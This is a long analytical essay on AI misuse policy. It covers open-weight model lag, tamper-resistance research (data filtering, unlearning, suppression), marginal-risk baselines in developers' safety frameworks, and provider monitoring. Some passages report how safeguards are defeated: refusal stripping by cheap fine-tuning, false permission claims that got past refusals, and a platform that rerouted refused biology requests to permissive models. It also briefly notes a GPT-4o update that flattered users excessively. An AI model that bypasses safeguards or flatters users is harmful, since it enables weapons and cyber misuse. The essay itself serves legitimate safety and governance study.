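Uren calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He argues that everyday hacking no longer requires the newest models and that open-weight models keep improving. He expects everyone will eventually have something like Mythos 5 on their desk, and thinks governments should focus on better security. He wrote this in June, before GLM-5.3 was released, which strengthened his case.

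AISI and Anthropic accept that the best open-weight models will probably keep following the closed ones, but they value the delay. AISI calls it preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before attackers have similar models without safeguards.

The value of the lag depends on how quickly defenders act, so both sides could agree on its length and still disagree about its value. Suppose defenders need ten months to adapt to a new hacking ability, and attackers get it five months later than defenders do. Restricting the closed model then cuts the period of danger from ten months to five. If defenders need three years, the same delay shortens that period by only about 14%. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, who observes that a ransomware gang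 can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. This is an argument against open release, but it also implies that a delay of a few months may be too short for the organisations that most need it.

Restricting a closed model delays misuse only if the restriction works. The hacker Uren describes met almost no resistance. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one request and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. This is good evidence against relying on refusals, but weaker evidence against a limited release like Anthropic's of Mythos Preview, because outsiders could not get an account.

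Uren himself sees value in temporary setbacks when police impose them. In the same newsletter, he discusses an international operation against networks that spread malware. Several networks came back within three to six months, but he considers the work worthwhile because criminals had to spend time and effort rebuilding, and he compares it to mowing a lawn. The lag of four to seven months for open-weight models is about as long. Nobody can take back published weights, but developers can restrict each new closed model, so attackers would stay several months behind as long as open-weight developers take that long to catch up.

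The lag could also grow. Alibaba has kept the weights of its newest flagship model private, and if other leading open-weight developers do the same, the best available substitute will improve more slowly. But if Z.ai and one or two others keep releasing their weights, the other developers' decisions will matter much less, because a misuser needs only one good model.

### Tasks for which an old model is enough

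Open-weight models' lag matters only while a task is too hard for the ones people already have. A phishing email has to be fluent and believable, and open-weight models have managed that for several generations, so a closed model that writes better prose adds little for the sender. Fake sexual images are similar, since sellers were already producing them in 2023. For these uses the effective lag is zero, and a safeguard on the best closed model helps mainly by stopping people who don't look for another tool.

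*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) found that internet searches and unrestricted open-weight models were enough to solve most of the tasks in many standard misuse tests, so measuring what a stronger model adds requires harder tasks.

Building new exploits for a well-protected browser was one of those harder tasks for most of 2026. In April, an attacker who wanted a model that could do this reliably enough to be useful would have needed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to vetted organisations. Since late August, attackers have been able to download GLM-5.3, so a refusal from a hosted model now hinders a well-equipped group much less than it did in the spring.

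Open-weight models may catch up on a different schedule in biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did, but answering more questions is not evidence that the answers would help someone make a weapon.

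## Can safeguards be built into open weights so that they last?

A safeguard trained into a model's weights comes with every downloaded copy, so it could limit misuse even when no provider is monitoring the model. Refusals are the usual safeguard of this kind, but they are easy to remove. Researchers have had more success keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model in the first place. But an attacker who has suitable data and knows how to train a model may be able to undo even this protection for less than $100.

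### Why refusals are easy to remove

A language model gains most of its knowledge during pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Developers later train it to refuse some requests, using much less training. This changes how the model responds but barely affects the knowledge stored in it, so an attacker who weakens the tendency to refuse does not have to teach the model anything.

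According to WXXI News, software can now remove a model's refusals in as little as a few minutes. This helps explain why the number of models on Hugging Face with their refusals removed has grown roughly tenfold since 2024. Sokhansanj collected 8,608 listings from the site for *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, the first large-scale study of models with altered safeguards. The number of distinct models is probably lower, because people often repost one model in several formats.

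Refusals can also disappear by accident. Companies often fine-tune an open-weight model on their own documents, and this can weaken its safeguards even when the documents are harmless.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals will not reveal dangerous information that the model never learned. An attacker has to train the model on that information, which takes data, computing power and some skill.

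O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering training data to remove knowledge related to biological weapons. They compiled a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for them. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to need further checking, and the strictest filter discarded the rest. A milder version used a small AI model to check some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

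O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on the filtered data and one on everything. The test questions covered weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. Many of the original multiple-choice questions were easy to guess, and choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the most guessable questions and added a version in which the model could not see the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version.

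The filtered models showed no loss of ability in subjects outside biology. However, they were trained only briefly, and other models of the same size performed better. The filters also discarded many harmless documents, which could matter more in a commercial product.

To imitate an attacker, they fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps (small adjustments to the weights), more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

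An attack of 10,000 steps still takes little work. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that it would cost about $50 in computing. They treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge, but O'Brien and colleagues describe the models as resistant up to that point, so a full recovery might cost somewhat more.

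The $50 figure also assumes that the attacker already has the right text. The researchers who built the collection of 24,453 documents reported spending over $200,000 on it and on related collections and tests. O'Brien and colleagues therefore think that data may be a bigger obstacle than computing power, and that dangerous material would be harder to assemble than their harmless stand-in. But once someone has assembled it, others can copy it.

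### When the missing data is public

Maiwald and colleagues studied a case in which the data is easy to find. Protein language models learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins, and biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus, so some developers leave viral sequences out of the training data.

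The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. Filtering out the viral proteins made the models worse at predicting viral sequences and had almost no effect on their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences, most of which are public, restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive recovery took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. It also made the models slightly worse at predicting non-viral proteins.

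Larger models cost more to restore. The largest took three to six times as much computing as one about a fifth of its size. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with GLM-5.3's 700 billion parameters would cost roughly $11,000 to $18,000. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates a long way from a different kind of model. That cost would deter most individuals but not a well-funded group.

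These tests show that an attacker can undo the filter with few resources. But they measured predictions about viral proteins rather than the ability to make a weapon, so they don't show how dangerous the restored model would be.

### Newer ways to keep knowledge out

A filter that works on whole documents must either keep a dangerous passage in an otherwise harmless article or discard the entire article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because the models they could train were too small to have dangerous abilities.

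Their largest model trained on filtered tokens, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a much weaker effect, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with one-thirtieth of the computing power. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It also lost a little ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine, but none that the researchers could detect in more distant subjects.

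Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with a second defence, suppression. Throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that made the model worse at predicting medical text. The table gives their results for models with about one billion parameters. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, and the figures show the increase over an unfiltered model. The last column shows how many tokens of medical research an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as the unfiltered one.

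| Defence | Increase in medical loss | Increase in biology loss | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 4.09 | 0.59 | 2.09 million |

With suppression, the attack had to be about 20 times as long as with document filtering alone, and biology performance was only slightly worse. This advantage grew with model size. But two million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the model's original training text. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack, the suppressed model also lost its advantage over token filtering on medical questions.

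These figures do not show that suppression is weaker than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, which withstood 305 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used a larger model and a different subject, and they tested whether the model could answer questions. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model could predict medical text as well as the unfiltered one. Nobody has yet tested suppression on a model close to the size of the leading open-weight ones.

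### Unlearning

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. It takes less compute than filtering because the developer doesn't have to train a model from scratch. One method pushes the model's internal responses to dangerous topics towards random values and is meant to leave its responses to other topics unchanged.

The unlearned model (third row of the table) did worst on medical questions before the attack, but restoring it took only 1.5 times as many tokens as restoring the model that used document filtering alone. A developer who tested the models only before an attack would therefore have chosen the wrong defence.

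O'Brien and colleagues found the same problem with circuit breaking, a related method that scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics. It worked about as well as filtering when they only asked the models questions, and it did little damage to general ability. But after they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the dangerous knowledge quickly came back. Fine-tuning on the same articles had no such effect on the filtered models.

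Unlearning probably hides knowledge without erasing it, so a small change to the weights can expose it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that researchers have defeated leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

### Training against simulated tampering

Developers can also train a model to resist tampering. During training, they repeatedly tamper with the model to bring out the unwanted behaviour, then adjust its weights so that the same tampering works less well. They hope the model will also resist attacks that were not used in training.

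O'Brien and colleagues combined one version of this method with circuit breaking, using four steps of simulated attack for each training step. The combination resisted some cleverly worded prompts better than circuit breaking alone, but fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid it too. They did not test TAR, a better-known method, because it was expensive and difficult to use. Other researchers had already found that TAR held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and less capable in unrelated subjects.

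Simulated attacks cover only a small part of what a real attacker can try. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), notes that inventors of defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers test them, the best last for only several hundred steps. Some of the reviewers also worked on *Deep Ignorance*, so they are not neutral about rival methods. However, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also found that simple attacks can defeat defences meant to survive fine-tuning.

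Results are difficult to compare because each team chooses its own attacks and measure of success. To make them comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) puts 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Developers rarely publish such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release.

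### Supplying the missing knowledge from documents

An attacker may not need to change a filtered model. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The filtered models answered these well when given the relevant summary. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the documents.

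O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document could also read it without AI. That is a good reply when the misuser wants a single fact, but a weaker one when a beginner needs help understanding a technical paper or combining several. But a model that knows little about a subject may also be bad at finding the right papers, as human beginners are. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

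Filtering works best on precise technical knowledge that appears in a small, recognisable part of the training data, so it is most promising for biological weapons. It has not reliably stopped models from producing abusive text or complying with harmful requests, since these do not depend on specialist facts. Attackers and defenders in hacking need much of the same knowledge, and Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether a filter could separate offensive from defensive knowledge. Filtering is least useful for fraud and propaganda, where there is more evidence of actual misuse, because tasks such as composing a phishing email require only ordinary writing.

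### Why one resistant model is not enough

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over 3 million times a month.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that Z.ai temporarily limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners before publishing its weights. Even if Z.ai's next model resists tampering, misusers can keep using GLM-5.3, so the new model would at best stop their tools from improving.

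Even when a safeguard lasts, its effect on total harm depends on what other developers do. Suppose five developers are about to release equally capable models, and each has a 90% chance of including a lasting safeguard. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one model lacks a lasting safeguard, and misusers can all choose that one. The safeguards on the other models then protect nobody from those misusers, whereas a steering lock at least protected the car it was fitted to.

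The unprotected model may also be the best one available. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It also found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop software exploits, so misusers did not have to remove them for that purpose.

Tampering costs are also easy to share. If one person spends $79 restoring a model and 1,000 others download it, the cost is about 8 cents per download.

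### The case for safeguards that people can remove

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any safeguard. They think the realistic aim is to make harmful tampering "sufficiently onerous". By that standard, even ordinary refusals have some value. Someone who downloads the official version of a model and asks for help with a crime may get a refusal, and must then learn that versions without refusals exist and find one. Opportunistic misusers may not bother. No study has measured how many stop at this point, but the developer loses little by including refusals.

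A model stripped of its safeguards could be worse than one that merely answers harmful requests, because it may also encourage the user. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre, told NPR, in a report that WXXI News carried, that some stripped models respond with cheerful praise to a user's plan to build a bomb. He worries about the effect on isolated people, who may be among those most likely to use whatever version they find first.

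Determined people find models whose safeguards have been removed. WXXI News reports that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. The claim is unverified, but if it is true, refusals in the model's official version would not have prevented the research.

Filtering should hold up better than refusals against people who share altered models. People who strip the refusals from a model can defend the result as a general-purpose tool. To share a filtered model with the missing knowledge restored, someone would have to collect data on dangerous biology, train the model on it and publish the result. Fewer people would be willing to do that, and hosting sites would have a clearer reason to delete the model. But Casper and colleagues warn that these sites already struggle to find models that break their rules.

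Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, whose software removes refusals, is preparing in case such sites ban stripped models. He argues that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in power structure forever". Filtering is a bigger obstacle to his aims than refusal training, because his software cannot restore knowledge that a model never had. Filtering also denies that knowledge to honest users, including biologists with good reasons to want it.

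As a possible compromise, a developer could concentrate the dangerous knowledge in a small set of parameters during training. Maiwald and colleagues explain that the developer could then delete those parameters from the version it publishes and offer the complete model only to trusted users. An attacker could still try to add the missing knowledge to the published version.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes safeguards built into open weights as promising but at an early stage, and notes that people can still get around the protections on closed models. For now, a developer releasing open weights could reasonably filter the most dangerous biology out of the training data and train the model to refuse other harmful requests. The filter would make a determined misuser spend time and money. The refusals would mainly stop people who weren't trying very hard.

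## What does marginal risk measure, and against which baseline?

Marginal risk, the risk a model adds to that from existing tools, is the result of a subtraction:

marginal risk = risk with the model available − risk in the baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a new model adds to a baseline of existing tools and models. The baseline may include only books and search engines, or also every open-weight model that people can already download. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of carrying out some attack with a search engine, 10% with the best open-weight model, and 11% with a new model. The new model adds nine percentage points over the search engine, but only one over the open-weight model.

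A developer deciding on a safeguard needs the one-point figure, because without it the developer may take credit for preventing misuse that only moved elsewhere. But a developer that looks only at that figure can overlook the 11%.

### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

The best-known version of this argument comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors worked at universities or non-profits, but some worked at Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. Kapoor and colleagues thought people disagreed about these models partly because they were making different comparisons. An open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, for example, but so can the internet.

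Their framework has six steps. The table shows how they applied it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Making fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances or public figures |
| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have free tools for this | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping tools, and one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
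| 3. Describe the existing defences | Defenders search for flaws too, and use several layers of protection | Platforms take down known images, but the software is already widespread |
| 4. Look for evidence that open models add risk | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model | Non-experts can use models adapted to depict a particular person, and there are documented victims |
| 5. Ask how easily defences could adapt | Defenders can use the same models and know their own systems better | Some models run on a phone, so stopping their spread is not feasible, but platforms can act against the images |
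| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already out |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in the first case and a considerable amount in the second. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out or only partly covered some of the steps. They added that an incomplete study may still be correct, but it doesn't show on its own that open models increase the risk.

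The conclusion about software flaws no longer holds. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no attacker who had succeeded with an open model, and they assumed defenders would stay ahead. By September 2026, GLM-5.3 was producing working Chrome exploits in Anthropic's tests, at a rate close to that of a model Anthropic had restricted to defenders. The framework still works, but someone has to repeat its fourth and fifth steps whenever models improve substantially.

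President Biden had ordered the US Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open models, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, published the report in July 2024. The agency assessed marginal risk and recommended that the government monitor open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. This recommendation put the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. The case for placing it there is weaker when a mistake can't be corrected later, and published weights can't be recalled.

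Kapoor and colleagues did not intend the framework to settle release decisions by itself. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks, and it cannot cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### Testing the model and testing people

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss as an open-weight model in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking, to imitate what a capable attacker might do with the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) explains that OpenAI put more emphasis on comparing the model with existing technology than it had for earlier releases, because it could do little about misuse once the weights were public.

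*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* included the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking in its baseline. It also tested Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate how much an open model might gain from web browsing and further training. It found that gpt-oss might slightly raise the biological capability available in open weights, but would not advance it substantially.

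OpenAI gave the hostile training only to its own model, although a real attacker could train any of the models compared. The test therefore probably overstated how much gpt-oss added, which is a safer error for a developer than understating it. A larger limitation is that a model that answers test questions well may not help anyone in a laboratory.

In a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues had 153 novices work with either AI models or the internet alone. The core task was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group. These percentages are consistent with four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have almost closed the gap.

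With so few successes, the estimate for individual tasks is more informative. Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiplied success per task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial is good evidence that AI models of mid-2025 could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of those who had the models failed. It is much weaker evidence that the models gave no help, and newer models may help more.

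The trial also used a different baseline from OpenAI's, because it measured what AI adds to the internet, while OpenAI measured what one model adds to other models. A trial could answer both questions by adding a third group of novices who used only an existing open-weight model. If that group did as well as the group with the newest model, the newest model would add little for novices, even if both groups did much better than the group with no AI.

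### What developers' policies allow

Safety frameworks set out how AI developers will respond if a model becomes dangerous. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to the risk their models add to that of competitors' models.

| Developer and version | Wording | Possible effect |
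|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A change must "not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm" | Weaker safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones |
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" | Weaker safeguards if a rival lacks equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Protection works "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection" | Weaker security if similar public models have weaker security |
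| Meta, February 2025 | The threat "would not occur without this particular model" | A model that isn't essential to the threat stays below the critical threshold |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Comparison includes "currently available open-weights models" | A lower risk rating |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" | A model may stay below the threshold |

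OpenAI sets the most detailed conditions for weakening safeguards in response to a rival's release. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must then judge that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and publish information to support the claim that they are stronger. Even when it doesn't use this clause, OpenAI considers the risk from other companies' models when it decides whether its own safeguards are sufficient.

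The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents two companies with the same rule from undercutting each other indefinitely. But it is easy to meet if the rival is an open-weight developer whose refusals anyone can remove, because almost any safeguard on a hosted model would be stronger.

In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. A company also won't necessarily use a clause that permits weaker safeguards. In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

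Anthropic's old clause also required the company to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to reduce it. Anthropic replaced the policy containing that clause in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July and has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay on the change, predicts that the move away from hard commitments will upset some people. It notes that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

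The governance research group GovAI feared that other companies would use Anthropic's new policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. But in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it said that on balance it preferred honesty about a company's constraints to promises the company would not keep. The policy also requires regular risk reports. According to the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these are meant to disclose when a model is dangerous in absolute terms even though it adds little to the danger from other models.

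In an earlier version, Google DeepMind also said more broadly that its adoption of safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, but it later removed that statement. The remaining clause on weaker security mainly concerns the theft of model weights, where the argument is most convincing, because guarding a model's weights prevents little misuse if a thief can download an equally capable model for free.

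Williams and colleagues read the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights. They found it less clear whether a company could use the same comparison to weaken safeguards against misuse. The code does require signatories to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

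*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies, criticizes Microsoft's policy for making the company's assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers also choose different baselines, including human performance. Two companies that both report a small marginal risk could therefore mean quite different things.

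### Is the other model really as dangerous?

A company that wants to relax a safeguard because of a rival has to know what the rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish either with confidence. Developers already struggle to assess their own models, and rivals may exaggerate a model's abilities or keep some of its protections secret. Even with GLM-5.3's weights available to everyone, for example, testers disagreed about whether the model was level with Mythos Preview or several months behind.

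A safeguard can still be useful when an equally capable rival model has none. Williams and colleagues list three conditions that must all hold for misuse to stay the same after a company weakens its safeguards: misusers must know about the rival model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The researchers consider the last condition unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can cause more harm when used together.

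The first two conditions may fail for casual misusers. If someone knows only ChatGPT, weakening its safeguards could enable misuse that would not otherwise have happened, even if a better tool were already free to download.

### When the baseline moves

Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 10% to existing risk, and counts all earlier releases as part of the baseline. Five models come out, and each adds 5%. Every one passes easily, but the increases compound:

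total risk after five releases = original risk × 1.05⁵ ≈ 1.28 × original risk

Risk has risen by about 28%, nearly three times the limit for a single release. After 15 releases, risk would have more than doubled, and the regulator would still have approved every one. If the regulator had measured from the original level, the second release would have brought the total increase to 10.25%, just over the limit.

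*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in total risk. It objects particularly to judging an open-weight release against earlier ones. Williams and colleagues also describe risk rising gradually while each company can reasonably judge its own contribution to be small. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has called the problem "risk creep".

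The calculation assumes that each release gives misusers something new. If the five models were equally capable and equally easy to use, the first might add 5% and the other four almost nothing. But new models often improve on their predecessors, and even one that is no more capable may be cheaper to run or may reach people who did not know about the others. Risk will rarely grow by a steady percentage, but small additions can accumulate.

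Percentages can also hide how much harm is at stake. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that the same 5% rise means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. It therefore recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. Absolute figures matter more as the baseline rises. If the original risk is 100 units of harm a year, the first release in the example adds 5 units and the fifth adds about 6, although both are 5% increases.

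### When every developer points to the others

The argument can also fail without any new capability. Suppose two hosted models are equally useful to misusers, who have no other substitute. Total harm is 100 units when neither model has safeguards and 20 when both do. When only one does, total harm is 95, because most misusers move to the other.

If both developers start with safeguards, neither can use marginal risk to justify removing them, because the first removal would add 75 units of harm. Once one developer has removed its safeguard, the other adds only 5 more units by doing the same. After that, each can truthfully say that restoring its own safeguard would prevent only 5 units of harm, even though restoring both would prevent 80.

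Meta's threshold has a similar problem. If two models could each enable the same attack, the attack would still be possible if one were unavailable, so neither is essential to it. Read literally, the rule would place both below the critical threshold, however serious the attack. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the rule in practice.

Williams and colleagues give the example of someone who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would be enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have become ill without the exposure at that mine, but some courts would still hold all five owners liable. Williams and colleagues do not claim that courts would treat AI developers the same way, but the example shows why a party can be responsible for harm even if its marginal contribution was negligible.

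The essay *marginal risk is bs* objects that reasoning about marginal risk discourages cooperation. It also argues that each leading developer's share of the total risk is not negligible, because there are only three to ten of them. If the total were a 10% chance of disaster and five developers shared it equally, each would account for two percentage points. That is a lot of risk for any company to accept, even if removing one developer would change the total very little.

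*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if a company counts competitors' future models in its baseline, it may behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. Companies that reason this way would help make each other's predictions come true.

There is also a serious case against restoring a safeguard alone. In the example, a developer that does so prevents only 5 units of harm, and it may refuse many legitimate users, including people like Hugging Face's investigators. OpenAI is right that a rival's unprotected model limits what its own safeguards can achieve. This limit can justify one company's decision once the others have acted, but it is a poor basis for a rule that every company follows.

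### Fixed baselines, running totals and joint commitments

The simplest fix is to keep the baseline constant. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* already does this for biological and chemical weapons. Under it, OpenAI assesses whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, so a later release by another company cannot change the answer. OpenAI sets no such date for hacking, where the lowest tier includes help equivalent to "publicly available resources". If those resources include open-weight models, the baseline will rise as the models improve.

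*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) likewise starts from the risk without any language models, which it estimates from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, and then calculates how much the models add. The baseline becomes harder to estimate as more attackers use AI, because fewer new cases will show what they could have done without it.

A fixed baseline also becomes less useful for comparing releases. Once models are far more helpful than the tools of 2021, every new one exceeds the threshold, even if it adds nothing to its predecessors. A regulator therefore needs a fixed baseline to show whether the total increase in risk has become dangerous, and a comparison with current models to show how much a particular release or safeguard would change it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently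 state which kind of baseline they use, though doing so would take little effort.

Someone could also keep a running total of the risk added by successive releases. In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI and Z.ai accept that small increases can add up to a substantial one, and ask developers to review periodically whether the threshold for release should change. But a developer reviewing its own models cannot easily see the total, and it has a reason to underestimate its share. A government institute that tests models from many companies would be better placed to keep the total.

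Joint commitments address the problem of developers citing each other. In the example of two hosted models, an agreement to restore both safeguards would prevent 80 units of harm, which neither company could achieve alone. The agreement would help much less if an equally capable open-weight model were already available. *Beyond the Binary* notes that, because there is no common standard, one company can publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release.

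### Would a fixed baseline be unfair to late developers?

Under a fixed baseline, the first company to release may use up most of the permitted increase in risk. A later company with an equally capable model could then be refused, even if its release would add almost no risk. The earlier model would stay available, and its developer would face less competition. Concordia AI and Z.ai argue that open weights help smaller companies and poorer countries take part in AI development, so a rule that favours whoever came first would lose some of those benefits.

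They propose basing the duties on how a model compares with the best closed models. An open-weight model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simplified evaluation and self-governance. Z.ai has an obvious interest in this rule, since it publishes open-weight models that usually trail the closed ones.

A developer should measure a release's marginal misuse risk against the most capable model that misusers can already get to help them. The best closed model is the right baseline only if misusers can use it. Suppose a closed model scores 100 on a test of hacking but has effective safeguards, and the best model without safeguards scores 50. A new open-weight model that scores 80 is well below the frontier, but it scores 30 points higher than the best model misusers could use before.

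This comparison can also favour open developers. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed models are safe, because their safeguards can fail too. In Talos's logs, a false claim of permission was often enough to get past a refusal. A hosted model that is this easy to misuse belongs in the baseline, and an open-weight model of the same ability then adds less risk than its critics might suppose.

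Late developers can fairly object to any rule that refuses a model only because others came first. For open-weight developers, that objection must be weighed against the fact that a release is permanent. Concordia AI and Z.ai themselves recommend stricter capability thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, because the developer loses control after publication. An open-weight developer has to estimate the added risk before release and cannot act on a better estimate later.

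## What is lost when users leave monitored models?

When people who misuse AI move from a hosted model to a local one, they escape the provider's monitoring, which can make their attempts more dangerous than they would have been on the hosted model. Safeguards also drive away legitimate users, including people who defend computer systems against attack.

### What a provider can see

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

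In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed project, at a military research institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated anyway and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to American models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its services.

The platform sent the scientists' requests through a service that keeps no record of their content. Anthropic learned how the platform worked largely because the platform's developers also used Claude, through other accounts, to build their software.

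Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks behind them, and told governments and other AI companies. The operator returned within days. The developers had already built a fallback that sent a request to a competitor's model when Claude refused it. They then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if a prohibited question reached Claude. The platform's customers did not have to look for a substitute themselves, and may not have known which model answered them.

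Anthropic also found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group test-fired a rocket and came back within hours to ask Claude why the test had failed. Governments and United Nations panels have usually had to learn about such programmes from recovered hardware and public sources. If the group had used only a local model, investigators would have had to rely on those slower methods. The group had already built a simulation toolkit that works offline without Claude, so banning the group probably did not end its work.

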